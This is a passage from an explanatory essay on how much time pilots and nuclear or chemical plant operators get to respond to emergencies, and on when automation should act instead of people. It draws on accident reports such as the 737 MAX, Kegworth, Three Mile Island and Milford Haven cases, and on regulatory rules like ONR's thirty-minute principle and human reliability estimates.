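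Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway, and the first officer had to ask a controller for the aircraft's altitude. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds. The crew corrected it, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes, or at least once every 18 seconds on average. The crew corrected each movement, but not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

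A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After the stabiliser moved unexpectedly several times, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect its motor. The captain then switched the motor back on, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The pilots trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered that flight manuals include an expanded version of the procedure, which told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suffered a similar sensor fault just after takeoff. The captain partly corrected the first nose-down movement and fully corrected the second. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and appears to have used them, but the aircraft was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the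 control column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two short electric corrections about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds after those corrections, MCAS acted again and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

Using preliminary accident reports, the NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed, and concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots. These alerts add to pilots' workload and make it harder to tell which procedure to follow. They can also narrow attention, so that pilots respond late or deal with the wrong problem first.

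Only one crew out of three managed the right response, so in the US nuclear regulator's terms it was feasible but not reliable. The Lion Air crew had minutes to act, so slow human reactions do not fully explain the case. The alerts slowed diagnosis, and MCAS kept undoing the pilots' corrections. The pilots would not have faced the emergency if the system had prevented one faulty sensor from moving the stabiliser.

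### What certification rules assumed

Boeing's assumptions followed official guidance. In the version of its flight test guide that applied to the MAX, the FAA assumed that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve unusual control forces, so those forces would not last for any significant time. That passage describes the timing of the pilot's response only as "immediate", whereas the nuclear guide described earlier uses estimated times.

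As of September 2019, US rules required cockpit alerts to be easy to notice and understand even when several came at once. But FAA guidance from 1988 let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly to a failure if, among other conditions, the warnings and controls were designed to minimise mistakes. The guidance did not clearly explain how to account for several alerts. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating how likely crews were to make mistakes with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but that manufacturers did not have to use them.

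It recommended that the FAA have manufacturers reassess every US-certified airliner whose safety case assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, considering all the likely alerts. It also asked for tested methods of checking such assumptions and for cockpit systems that would show pilots which action was most urgent. With these systems, pilots would diagnose the problem faster and still make the decision themselves.

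### Automatic systems that act in seconds

For decades, aviation has used the kind of narrow automatic device that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and even simple ones have been hard to get right. One example is spoilers, panels that rise from the wings at touchdown to press the aircraft onto its wheels so the brakes can grip. On many aircraft they rise automatically, so a computer has to detect the landing.

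As Inagaki recounts, the Boeing 737 originally used wheel speed to detect touchdown, but on a wet runway the tyres could slide without spinning up. The Boeing 747 and 757 used the tilt of the landing gear, but a burst tyre or turbulence could tilt it in the air. In 1993, wind kept one side of an Airbus A320 from settling properly on the runway at Warsaw. The spoilers stayed down for about nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the end.

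Airbus then added a rule that raises the spoilers by 10 degrees when only one side is firmly on the ground. This reduces lift and helps the other side settle, after which the spoilers rise fully. The small first movement is useful if the aircraft is landing and presumably does little harm if it is not, so the computer can make it before the landing is confirmed.

A device can also help carry out a decision that a pilot has already made. In 1995, a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali in Colombia when its ground-proximity warning sounded. The pilots immediately tried to climb, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting the brakes could have prevented the crash, and that a pilot would hardly ever want full thrust and speed brakes together.

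Newer warning systems on airliners compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. They give a first alert 40 to 60 seconds before a predicted collision with the ground and a more urgent one at 20 to 30 seconds, but the pilot must carry out the climb. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on some combat aircraft, the timed veto described earlier, takes over only when a person would no longer have time to act. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

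Suppose such an aircraft will hit the ground in 8 seconds and pulling up takes 5, so the pilot has 3 seconds to start. A computer that reacts almost instantly can leave nearly all of that time to the pilot, whereas a slower one would have to take over earlier and would override some pilots who were about to pull up, including some who were flying low on purpose. Waiting until the last moment does not protect against a false reading, so the system still needs reliable information about where the aircraft and the ground are.

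## Which aviation emergencies leave minutes, and what does haste do?

An engine failure on the runway gives a pilot one or two seconds to respond, but the same failure in the air may leave several minutes. *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (1998), a study by the US and European aerospace industry associations, AIA and AECMA, explains that both regions' rules require an airliner to be able to fly on safely after losing its most critical engine at the worst moment. The pilots have to keep the aircraft under control, but they can usually do that before they know what has broken. Some crews have nevertheless acted within seconds and crashed an aircraft that could have kept flying. Others lost options while still working out what had happened.

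### A slow response to many warnings

Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, left Singapore on 4 November 2010. About four minutes later, as it climbed through 7,000 feet, two bangs came from one of its four engines, where a turbine disc had burst. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, pieces of the disc pierced the wing, ripped open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. *A388, en-route Batam Island Indonesia, 2010* reports that the first warning was of an overheated turbine and that many others followed about different systems.

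The crew flew a holding pattern east of Singapore and completed the required actions for what ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) calls a "multitude of system failures" before landing safely with 440 passengers. The aircraft was not safe in the holding pattern, but it was stable enough for the crew to find out which systems still worked. If they had landed immediately, they might have discovered some of the faults only on the runway.

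### Two crews that shut down the wrong engine

On 8 January 1989 a Boeing 737 was climbing through 28,300 feet on its way from London to Belfast when a fan blade broke in its left engine. The aircraft shook and the pilots smelled burning. According to *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, and the first officer began to say "left", then said "right". Only 19 seconds after the shaking began, the captain ordered him to throttle back, and the first officer throttled back the right engine, which was working normally. The crew cut off its fuel after 2 minutes and 7 seconds.

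The damaged engine kept running through the descent but lost power on the final approach, nearly 19 minutes after the first sign of trouble. The aircraft hit a motorway embankment 54 seconds later, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

Throttling back was reversible, and Trimble considers it a reasonable first step towards testing each engine in turn when a captain cannot tell which is at fault. But the shaking stopped as soon as the crew throttled back the good engine, probably because they had also disconnected the automatic throttle. They took this as proof that they had found the fault, and missed a gauge that, for about three minutes, showed maximum vibration in the left engine.

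Trimble judges that the crew still had time to restart the right engine when the captain called for more power from the left one, about 15 minutes after the shaking began. Another minute checking the gauges would have used about 7% of those 15 minutes. He attributes the wrong diagnosis to the crew's "too rapid reaction", but also thinks a warning light on the vibration gauges would probably have prevented it.

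The crew did not correct the mistake in the minutes that remained. About seven minutes after the shaking started, the captain began to review what had happened, but a radio message interrupted him and he never resumed. The first officer spent two minutes trying to set up the flight computer for the new destination. Many passengers had seen fire coming from the left engine and were puzzled when the captain announced that he had shut down the right one, but nobody told the crew.

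The crew of TransAsia Airways flight 235 had much less time. On 4 February 2015, their twin-propeller ATR 72 was climbing out of Taipei when an automatic system feathered the right propeller and raised the power of the left engine. Feathering turns a propeller's blades edge-on to the air, which reduces drag after an engine failure. The Aviation Safety Council's *TransAsia Airways Flight GE235* (2016), the official Taiwanese investigation, gives the times of what followed.

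| Time after the warning | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 s | The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot |
| 5 s | The same pilot announces a reduction in left-engine power; the other pilot asks for a cross-check, but the lever has already moved |
| 27 s | The pilot flying pulls the left lever back further, and the other pilot then confirms that the right engine has failed |
| 46 s | The fuel lever for the left engine is in the "off" position |
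| 89 s | The other pilot realises that both engines have lost power |
| 91 s | The pilot flying calls for a restart, at 545 feet |
| 109 s | The pilot flying recognises the mistake as the aircraft stalls |

The aircraft struck a taxi on an overpass and fell into a river about two minutes after the warning. Of the 58 people on board, 43 died. The last chance for a successful restart probably came between 46 and 91 seconds after the warning, since the Council concluded that too little height and time remained when the crew tried.

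The second pilot needed about half a minute to reach the right diagnosis. The crew could have waited that long, because the automatic system had already taken the urgent action and the aircraft could have climbed on its left engine. But the same system had probably caused the emergency. The Council traced the system's activation to an intermittent signal, which probably came from faulty soldered joints.

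Haste only partly explains this crash. The captain had struggled with engine failures in training, and the airline had not dealt with the risk. The crew had also left out the briefing before takeoff that would have prepared them for an engine failure.

### What 35 seconds cost US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds soon after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the captain took control 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the checklist five seconds later. Within a minute of the strike he had told the controller that they might end up in the Hudson River, and they landed on it about two and a half minutes after that. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries.

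Investigators used a simulator to find out whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Pilots who turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable runs. In another test, the investigators allowed 35 seconds for the crew to recognise the loss of thrust and decide what to do, and the aircraft did not reach a runway.

One run with a delay is weak evidence, and it doesn't show exactly when reaching a runway became impossible. But if a real crew needs about 35 seconds to understand the failure and choose a runway, there probably wasn't enough time to do so and still reach one. There was enough time to choose the river, because landing there remained possible for longer.

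A faster decision might not have been better. Even the simulator pilots, who did not have to work out what had happened, missed the runway in nearly half the runs. A real aircraft that fell short might have crashed in a crowded city. The captain called a return to LaGuardia an "irrevocable choice" because it would have ruled out every other option. The NTSB agreed that the river offered the best chance of survival.

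Some quick actions helped. About ten seconds after the aircraft hit the birds, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. The crew never reached this step in the checklist, but starting the unit kept the aircraft's electrical power and its protection against stalling. It would have done little harm if the main engines had recovered, so the captain did not need to be sure of the diagnosis first. Shutting down an engine, as the Kegworth crew did, requires much more certainty.

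The checklist itself wasted time because it was three pages long and Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew has longer to act. The pilots completed about a third of it. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because he could not tell how badly the birds had damaged them. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a separate checklist for low altitude, so that crews could use decisions others had made in advance.

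### Startle and the case for a pause

Startle is an involuntary response to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. The muscles tense, the heart beats faster and attention jumps to the source. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what happens, and it can last until they find an explanation. Both can push a pilot to act before understanding the problem. At Kegworth, for example, the crew faced a combination of noise, shaking and a smell of fire that they had never met in training or in service.

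Stress can also narrow attention, as the 737 MAX's many alerts could. The captain of flight 1549 said stress narrowed his attention as he concentrated on the flight path. The aircraft flew more slowly than he intended, which contributed to a hard landing on the water. The NTSB attributes the low speed partly to stress and a high workload.

One remedy is to train crews to pause, check that the aircraft is under control and agree on the problem before they touch anything. Under their written procedures, the Kegworth crew were already supposed to evaluate all the evidence before shutting down an engine, and the TransAsia crew were supposed to identify the failure first. Neither crew did so, which suggests that a written rule is not enough and that pilots may need to practise pausing under realistic conditions.

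AIA/AECMA found that in 1998 many simulators modelled engine faults inaccurately or left out the noise and vibration. Training concentrated on losing an engine at the most critical point of a flight and neglected the noise and vibration most likely to provoke a wrong response. Pilots who mainly practise the most urgent case may well learn to hurry in less urgent ones.

Experiments could test whether practice in pausing works by surprising trained and untrained crews with the same faults. They would need to include emergencies in which a pause does harm, such as an engine failure just below V1. Suppose a pause prevents a wrong action in 5 of every 100 emergencies that leave minutes, but makes the response too late in 50 of every 100 that leave only seconds. If a wrong action and a late response do equal harm, pausing is worthwhile only when the slower emergencies are more than ten times as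 common. Airlines can reduce the harm from pausing by teaching exceptions for situations that pilots can recognise beforehand, such as the takeoff run.

### Fires with a hidden deadline

A crew that smells smoke often cannot tell how much time it has. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *In-flight fire leading to collision with water* describes Swissair flight 111, which was flying from New York to Geneva on 2 September 1998 when the pilots noticed an odd smell. They blamed the air conditioning. They asked to divert after 3 minutes and 37 seconds, and chose Halifax just under 5 minutes after the first smell. At about 10 minutes they decided to dump fuel before landing, and they had agreed to turn away from the airport to do it.

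The pilots did not know that a fire was spreading above the ceiling at the front of the aircraft. Its systems began to fail after 13 and a half minutes, and it hit the sea 7 minutes later, killing all 229 people on board.

The crew may have had too little time to land even without the fuel dump. When they asked to divert, they were about 66 nautical miles from Halifax, and the systems began to fail just under 10 minutes later. To land before then, the aircraft would have had to average about 400 knots, including the descent from 33,000 feet and the slow final approach.

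The board also reviewed other in-flight fires, in which crews had an average of 17 minutes after detecting the fire (Flight Safety Foundation, 2001). If a crew took 5 of those minutes to choose an airport, they would have 12 left to descend and land, and fewer in a faster fire.

Most smells and smoke never develop into an uncontrolled fire, according to the same review, so a crew that waits will usually be right. But the rare uncontrolled fire can kill everyone on board. A sensible default is to head for the nearest suitable airport at once and look for the cause on the way. If the smell turns out to be harmless, the crew can cancel the diversion, having lost some fuel and time.

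### Automation that gives the crew time

An autopilot can keep an aircraft steady while its pilots think, but the Kegworth and TransAsia crews, who both shut down the wrong engine, disconnected theirs within 8 seconds. Trimble suggests that the Kegworth captain might have had a better chance of seeing the abnormal readings if he had left the autopilot on. The Aviation Safety Council found that disconnecting it added to the TransAsia pilot's workload and made it harder for him to assess the emergency.

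Newer systems can also land the aircraft. On 20 December 2025, a small twin-engine Beechcraft King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The automatic landing system engaged and landed the aircraft, McMillin reports in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system in control, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Garmin, the manufacturer, confirmed to AvBrief that this was the system's first use outside tests and demonstrations, according to *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*.

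Lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgment before the pilot notices. With the computer flying, the two pilots could deal with their masks first and then decide who should land. The Royal Australian Air Force, in a short training note on the event, credits the system with preserving "human decision space". But the pilots were conscious and might well have landed safely themselves, so this case shows that the system can work, not that it saved them. The system would matter more if both pilots had passed out, since extra time would not help them then. Automation can also fail during the emergency. On Swissair 111, an autopilot disconnected just as the other systems began to fail.

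### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write long reports about crashes and a few dramatic escapes, while an engine problem that a crew handles calmly may produce only a maintenance record. AIA/AECMA looked for accidents caused by a crew's inappropriate response to an engine fault that should have been harmless. It counted about three a year worldwide in normal service, and another two during training flights on which instructors simulated an engine failure. It also concluded that crews recognise and handle the "vast majority" of engine faults properly.

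The accident rate per departure had stayed roughly constant for many years, although engines had become much more reliable. AIA/AECMA infers that crews had become more likely to respond badly to a fault. If faults become half as common and the accident rate stays the same, the risk per fault doubles. This may be because fewer pilots had dealt with a real engine failure, or because better engineering had mainly removed the easy faults and left the confusing ones. Not all the inappropriate responses were hasty, since some pilots simply lost control of the aircraft.

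None of these figures measures the share of emergencies that allow a crew to wait, and estimating it from accident reports can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that out of 1,000 emergencies, 950 leave minutes and 50 leave only seconds, and that each group produces 10 crashes. Half the accident reports would then concern emergencies that left only seconds, though these made up just 5% of the total. An airline that relied on those reports would think the two kinds were equally common. It would then reject the pause in the earlier example, which is worthwhile only if emergencies that leave minutes outnumber the others by more than ten to one. The true ratio is 19 to one, so the pause would be worthwhile. To find the real ratio, airlines would need flight recorder data from emergencies that ended safely as well as from crashes.

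## Why do nuclear plants give operators thirty minutes?

Pilots can't control how much time they have in an emergency, but nuclear plant designers can often give operators more time to respond to a fault. They can install systems that handle the first half hour automatically, and many regulators expect them to. This resembles Inagaki's proposal for takeoffs, in which authority depends on the time left, except that plant designers decide when operators will take over long before a fault occurs.

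### The rule and its timeline

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains the rule in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors. If a fault could become dangerous in less than about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically, and the plant should then stay safe for about 30 minutes even if the operators do nothing.

The thirty-minute allowance affects how large the equipment has to be. If a reactor needs 2 tonnes of emergency cooling water a minute, and an operator eventually has to open a valve to a second supply, the first tank must hold at least 60 tonnes to last the thirty minutes.

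Suppose a fault requires a safety system that operators start by hand. The table follows ONR's timeline for such a case, with invented times.

| ONR's label | What happens | Minutes after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs the safety system | 0 |
| T1 | An alarm tells the operators | 1 |
| Tp | The operators have diagnosed the fault and are ready to act | 13 |
| T2 | The safety analysis may first assume that they act | 31 |
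| Tc | They finish the action | 37 |
| T3 | Last moment at which the system can start and still work | 45 |
| T4 | The plant reaches a safe state | 60 |

The crew needs 12 minutes after the alarm to diagnose the fault and 6 to act. If they acted as soon as they had the diagnosis, they would finish at minute 19, with 26 minutes to spare. But the safety analysis has to assume that they start acting at minute 31, half an hour after the alarm, which leaves only 8 minutes to spare.

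If the action had to be finished by minute 35, a real crew would probably still finish with 16 minutes to spare. But the design would fail ONR's test, and the designers would have to automate the action or slow the fault down, perhaps with a bigger tank. The 30 minutes is a minimum, so if the crew needed 40 minutes for the diagnosis, the analysis would have to allow 40. It applies only once, at the start of an event, and later developments do not start another 30-minute period.

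### A principle, not a measurement

ONR calls the 30 minutes a "deterministic design principle", which is meant to make designers provide safety systems large enough that the plant doesn't depend on quick human action. It is based on the assumption that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet knowing what is wrong. ONR says that the figure is not an estimate of how long operators take to understand a fault, and that it isn't based on a systematic analysis of the time they need. Such an analysis would give a different answer for each fault and control room.

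A hospital alarm designer can't conclude from the nuclear rule that people need 30 minutes to understand an emergency. But a fixed number has the advantage of being hard to argue down. If the time were measured instead, an engineer who wanted to avoid paying for an automatic valve could probably find reasons why a good crew would need only 12 minutes.

The thirty-minute rule covers faults that the plant's designers planned for. Analysts use realistic times instead when they estimate the overall probability of an accident or study severe accidents beyond the design. ONR tells inspectors to be very cautious about claims of fast human action in severe accidents, because crews have met them only in exercises. ONR allows exceptions for older plants, but the owner has to show why automation is not reasonably practicable.

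ONR also accepts that 30 minutes can be too long for simple tasks, and gives the example of a crane driver. The driver is already at the controls and doesn't need to diagnose the fault, because only a few things can go wrong and all of them are obvious. The right response is always to stop, which puts the crane in a safe state. This suggests that operators need the 30 minutes mostly to work out what has happened, since pressing a button rarely takes long.

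### Three Mile Island and the ban on switching safety systems off

During the 30 minutes, operators should not be able to disable or weaken a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it. They may start a system before the automatic signal does or step in if a system fails.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows what can happen when operators are able to turn off automatic protection. On 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost coolant.

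The operators did not know about the leak. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it. They also saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and they had been trained not to let it fill up. The level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. Within about five minutes of the first fault, they had stopped one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other.

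About half of the reactor core eventually melted, though little radiation escaped. President Carter's commission concluded that the event would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. They had acted early on a plausible but wrong diagnosis, while more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. A ban like ONR's would have kept the pumps running, because the pressure stayed low enough to require them.

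The accident also suggests that 30 minutes to think would not have been enough. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had recently arrived suggested closing a backup valve behind it. As at Kegworth, the people who made the first diagnosis did not correct it. This is only one case, but bringing in someone new may help more than giving the same people another half hour.

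The ban also has a weakness. ONR treats a safety system as working correctly if it responds properly to a current signal, but that signal can be false. This happened on the Boeing 737 MAX, where the one crew that survived had overridden MCAS. The ban is easier to defend in a reactor, because unnecessary cooling water usually does much less harm than a lack of cooling water, and reactors normally compare several sensors before acting. Where a false activation can be as deadly as a failure to activate, operators need a way to stop the machine.

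### How other regulators count the time

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses 30 minutes, but it counts from the start of the fault, whereas ONR counts from when the operators learn of it. If an alarm takes 5 minutes to sound, WENRA's rule leaves the crew 25 minutes and ONR's leaves 30. WENRA allows designs that need earlier action if the owner justifies it and crews regularly practise it in a full simulator. Its rule covers only reactors, while ONR also applies the principle to other nuclear facilities.

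The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests a minimum of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no fixed 60-minute rule and warns that an hour may be too short. If the control room directs the action, ONR wants 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus the time needed to pass on the instruction, reach the equipment and operate it. If the call takes 5 minutes, the walk 20 and a stiff valve 15, the total is 70 minutes.

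The American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-58.8 instead bases the time on how often a fault is likely to occur. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the times from the standard's 1994 edition. In the table, n is the number of separate steps, such as turning a switch, in the action.

| Expected frequency at one reactor | Minutes for diagnosis | Minutes for action | Total for one step |
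|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

Unlike the 30-minute rule, these times are based partly on measurements, from simulator tests in the 1980s, but they are not predictions. An older edition of the standard, which GlobalSpec quotes on its website, describes them as minimum values for plant design and says they should not determine the times in procedures or training. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers methods for calculating and validating the time each action needs.

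### Is thirty minutes too cautious?

Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean company that designs nuclear plants, object that a uniform 30 minutes is too conservative for common faults. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that draws coolant out of the reactor system during normal operation. Safety analyses for Korean plants class this break as fairly common and assume that operators act after 30 minutes. In the American design on which those plants are based, the same break falls in a rarer category, yet the US regulator accepts operator action after 10 minutes. The table would give 7 or 14 minutes, depending on the category.

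If coolant leaks at a constant rate, assuming that operators take 30 minutes to act instead of 7 makes the calculated loss more than four times as large. A plant may then seem close to its safety limits, and its owner may pay for equipment that adds little protection.

This criticism is fair if the 30 minutes is meant as a prediction, but weaker if it is a design principle, which is supposed to hold even when a crew is slow. Operators also don't know at first whether they face a common fault or a rare one. Three Mile Island began with a loss of feedwater, which was not unusual, and became a rare accident only because a valve stuck. Five minutes for diagnosis would have been reasonable for the loss of feedwater but far too short once the valve stuck. Lee and colleagues themselves say that engineers would have to check whether the shorter times suit Korean plants already in operation.

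The United States considered requiring more automation and decided against it. NRC's *Item B-17* describes how the commission took up the question in 1978. In a 1982 estimate, its staff assumed the following failure rates:

| Who or what acts | Assumed failures |
|---|---|
| Trained operators, soon after a fault | 1 in 100 |
| Trained operators, later and under less stress | 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic controls | 1 in 10,000 |

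On these assumptions, automating an early action makes failure 100 times less likely, compared with 10 times for a later one, which is a good argument for automating early actions first. But the staff had chosen round numbers, and they warned that a proper analysis could change their cost-benefit estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. They estimated the total cost at $72 million.

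According to the conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the commission hoped in the early 1990s that a revised ANS-58.8 would settle the matter. In 2000 it closed the issue without a new requirement, reasoning that better training, plant-specific simulators and new emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. The new procedures tell crews to respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, so they can often act correctly before they know the cause. Unlike ONR's rule, which gives crews more time, this approach reduces the time they need. Under NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), commission staff still review a plant's plan to replace an automatic action with a manual one if the change could matter for safety.

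### A curve of failure against time

Guttmann and Swain's 1983 *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* gives the best-known estimate of how quickly the risk of a wrong diagnosis falls. Its standard curve gives the probability that a control-room crew has still not correctly diagnosed a single abnormal event after a given time.

| Time since the alarm | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
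|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| About a day | 1 in 100,000 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra 10 minutes makes failure ten times less likely. The next tenfold reduction takes another half hour, and the one after that takes most of a day. If the curve is right, extra time starts to help much less after roughly 30 minutes, so the British rule looks well chosen, even though ONR did not derive it this way.

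The evidence for the curve is poor. *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation* (Kancev and Hausherr, 2025) notes that the handbook relies on judgement and sparse data, largely from the 1960s and mostly from outside the nuclear industry. Guttmann and Swain themselves allowed a factor of ten either way at 30 minutes, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The curve also takes little account of factors other than time, such as whether the alarms are clear or the crew has practised the fault.

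Other methods have the same problem. With a few exceptions, the error probabilities in the methods the NRC used before its newest one come directly or indirectly from the same handbook. Agreement between two of those methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

Kancev and Hausherr, who work at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, tested how much the choice of method matters there. For 25 emergency actions, they replaced the curve with a method based on how long crews take in simulators. The estimated probability of failure rose from 0.45% to 5.3% for one action and fell from 1.4% to 0.34% for another. The change of method alone lowered the calculated frequency of damage to the reactor core by about a third.

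The action whose estimate rose from 0.45% shows how the second method works. The method starts with a typical response time of 60 minutes, then multiplies it by 1.28 because the crew is under pressure and by 1.44 because the controls are only adequate. The result is about 111 minutes, which makes a late response much more likely. But the simulator data behind this method are not public, and the method in effect assumes that a crew will always reach the right diagnosis if it has enough time, which is hard to accept after Three Mile Island.

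The evidence is better on what operators do once they know what is wrong. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) examined the simulator tests that American operators take to keep their licences. The operators had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or about 1.1%. Estimates from a simplified procedure that Swain published in 1987 were about twice as high on average. They were close for tasks with a low estimated risk of failure but much too high for tasks with a high one, which suggests that the procedure errs on the side of caution. But candidates in an exam expect trouble, and the results were for individuals rather than crews. The study also did not test the diagnosis curve.

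### Calculating the chance of being too late

A newer American method separates failures caused by lack of time from other mistakes. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, first estimate the probability that a crew makes a serious mistake even with enough time. They then calculate the chance of being too late, as in the earlier tank example, but with a formula that works for distributions of any shape:

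P(late) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] g(t) dt

Here F(t) is the probability that the crew has finished by time t, and g(t) describes how likely each possible deadline is. For every possible deadline, the formula takes the chance that the crew has not finished and weights it by the chance of that deadline. The two kinds of failure then combine as follows:

P(failure) = 1 − [1 − P(mistake)] × [1 − P(late)]

Time pressure can also cause mistakes, and the method counts these in P(mistake).

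NRC staff recommend a lognormal distribution for the time crews need, in which most crews finish near the median and a few take much longer. The usual value for its spread is 0.28, which comes from records of control-room actions. At that value, one crew in 20 takes more than about 1.6 times the median.

Suppose a crew has to connect a portable generator, and the median time is 30 minutes with a spread of 0.28. Nine crews in ten would then take between 19 and 48 minutes. Suppose also that the batteries last for a median of 45 minutes, and that this time is lognormal too, with a spread of 0.15. If the two times are independent, the formula reduces to

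P(late) = Φ(−ln(45/30) / √(0.28² + 0.15²)) = Φ(−1.28) ≈ 0.10

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The typical crew has 15 minutes to spare, but about one in ten is too late. The next table also shows the effect of larger batteries, with an assumed 2% chance of a serious mistake.

| Median battery life | Chance of being too late | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 10% | 12% |
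| 60 minutes | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 90 minutes | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Extending battery life from 45 to 60 minutes removes most of the risk. Extending it from 60 to 90 helps much less, because nearly all the remaining failures are mistakes that more time does not prevent. At that point the money would be better spent on training or clearer instructions. Guttmann and Swain's curve would not show this, because its probability of failure keeps falling as time passes.

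The chance of being late depends heavily on the spread assumed for the battery life and the crew's time. Treating the battery life as exactly 45 minutes would give 7% instead of 10%. The NRC staff warn that crews' times may vary more outside the control room, where a generator would be. If the spread of the crew's time were 0.4 instead of 0.28, the chance of being late with 60-minute batteries would rise from 1.5% to about 5%. The newer method makes its assumptions easier to see and test, but it still needs good timings, preferably from the plant in question.

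The same calculation works for much shorter deadlines. The NRC has applied it to a case in a confined space with only 60 seconds available.

### Alarms in chemical and oil plants

Chemical plants and refineries also count on operators to respond to alarms, but usually allow them less time. Their engineers often list the independent safeguards against an accident and multiply their probabilities of failure. An alarm counts as one of these safeguards only if the operator has enough time to respond. A common minimum is 10 minutes for a simple action in the control room, and longer if someone has to walk to a valve. Even then, engineers usually assume that the response will fail one time in ten.

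Suppose a storage tank would overfill once in 10 years without safeguards. An alarm that fails one time in ten and an automatic shut-off that fails one time in a hundred would together reduce this to once in 10,000 years. If the alarm left the operator only 4 minutes to respond, the engineers could not count it as a safeguard, and the tank would overfill once in 1,000 years by their estimate. They could set the alarm to sound at a lower liquid level, which would give the operator the required 10 minutes, or add a second automatic device.

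The chemical industry's figure of one failure in ten at 10 minutes matches the value on Guttmann and Swain's curve, so it may come from the same handbook. If it does, it rests on the same weak data.

The 10-minute test also applies to one alarm at a time, but a serious fault can set off hundreds. On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stayed shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. About five hours after the storm, a pipe broke and released around 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded and injured 26 people.

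In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Even if they had divided the alarms equally, each would have had less than 5 seconds to read, understand and act on each one. British industry guidance from 1999 treats about ten alarms in the first ten minutes of a disturbance as manageable, and each operator received alarms at about 13 times that rate.

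The refinery's staff had nearly five hours to shut the unit down, so the shortage of time in the last few minutes was avoidable. An engineer who counts an alarm as protection should check which other alarms the same fault would trigger, and whether the operator could still pick out the important one.

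## What happens when power grids and markets move faster than people?

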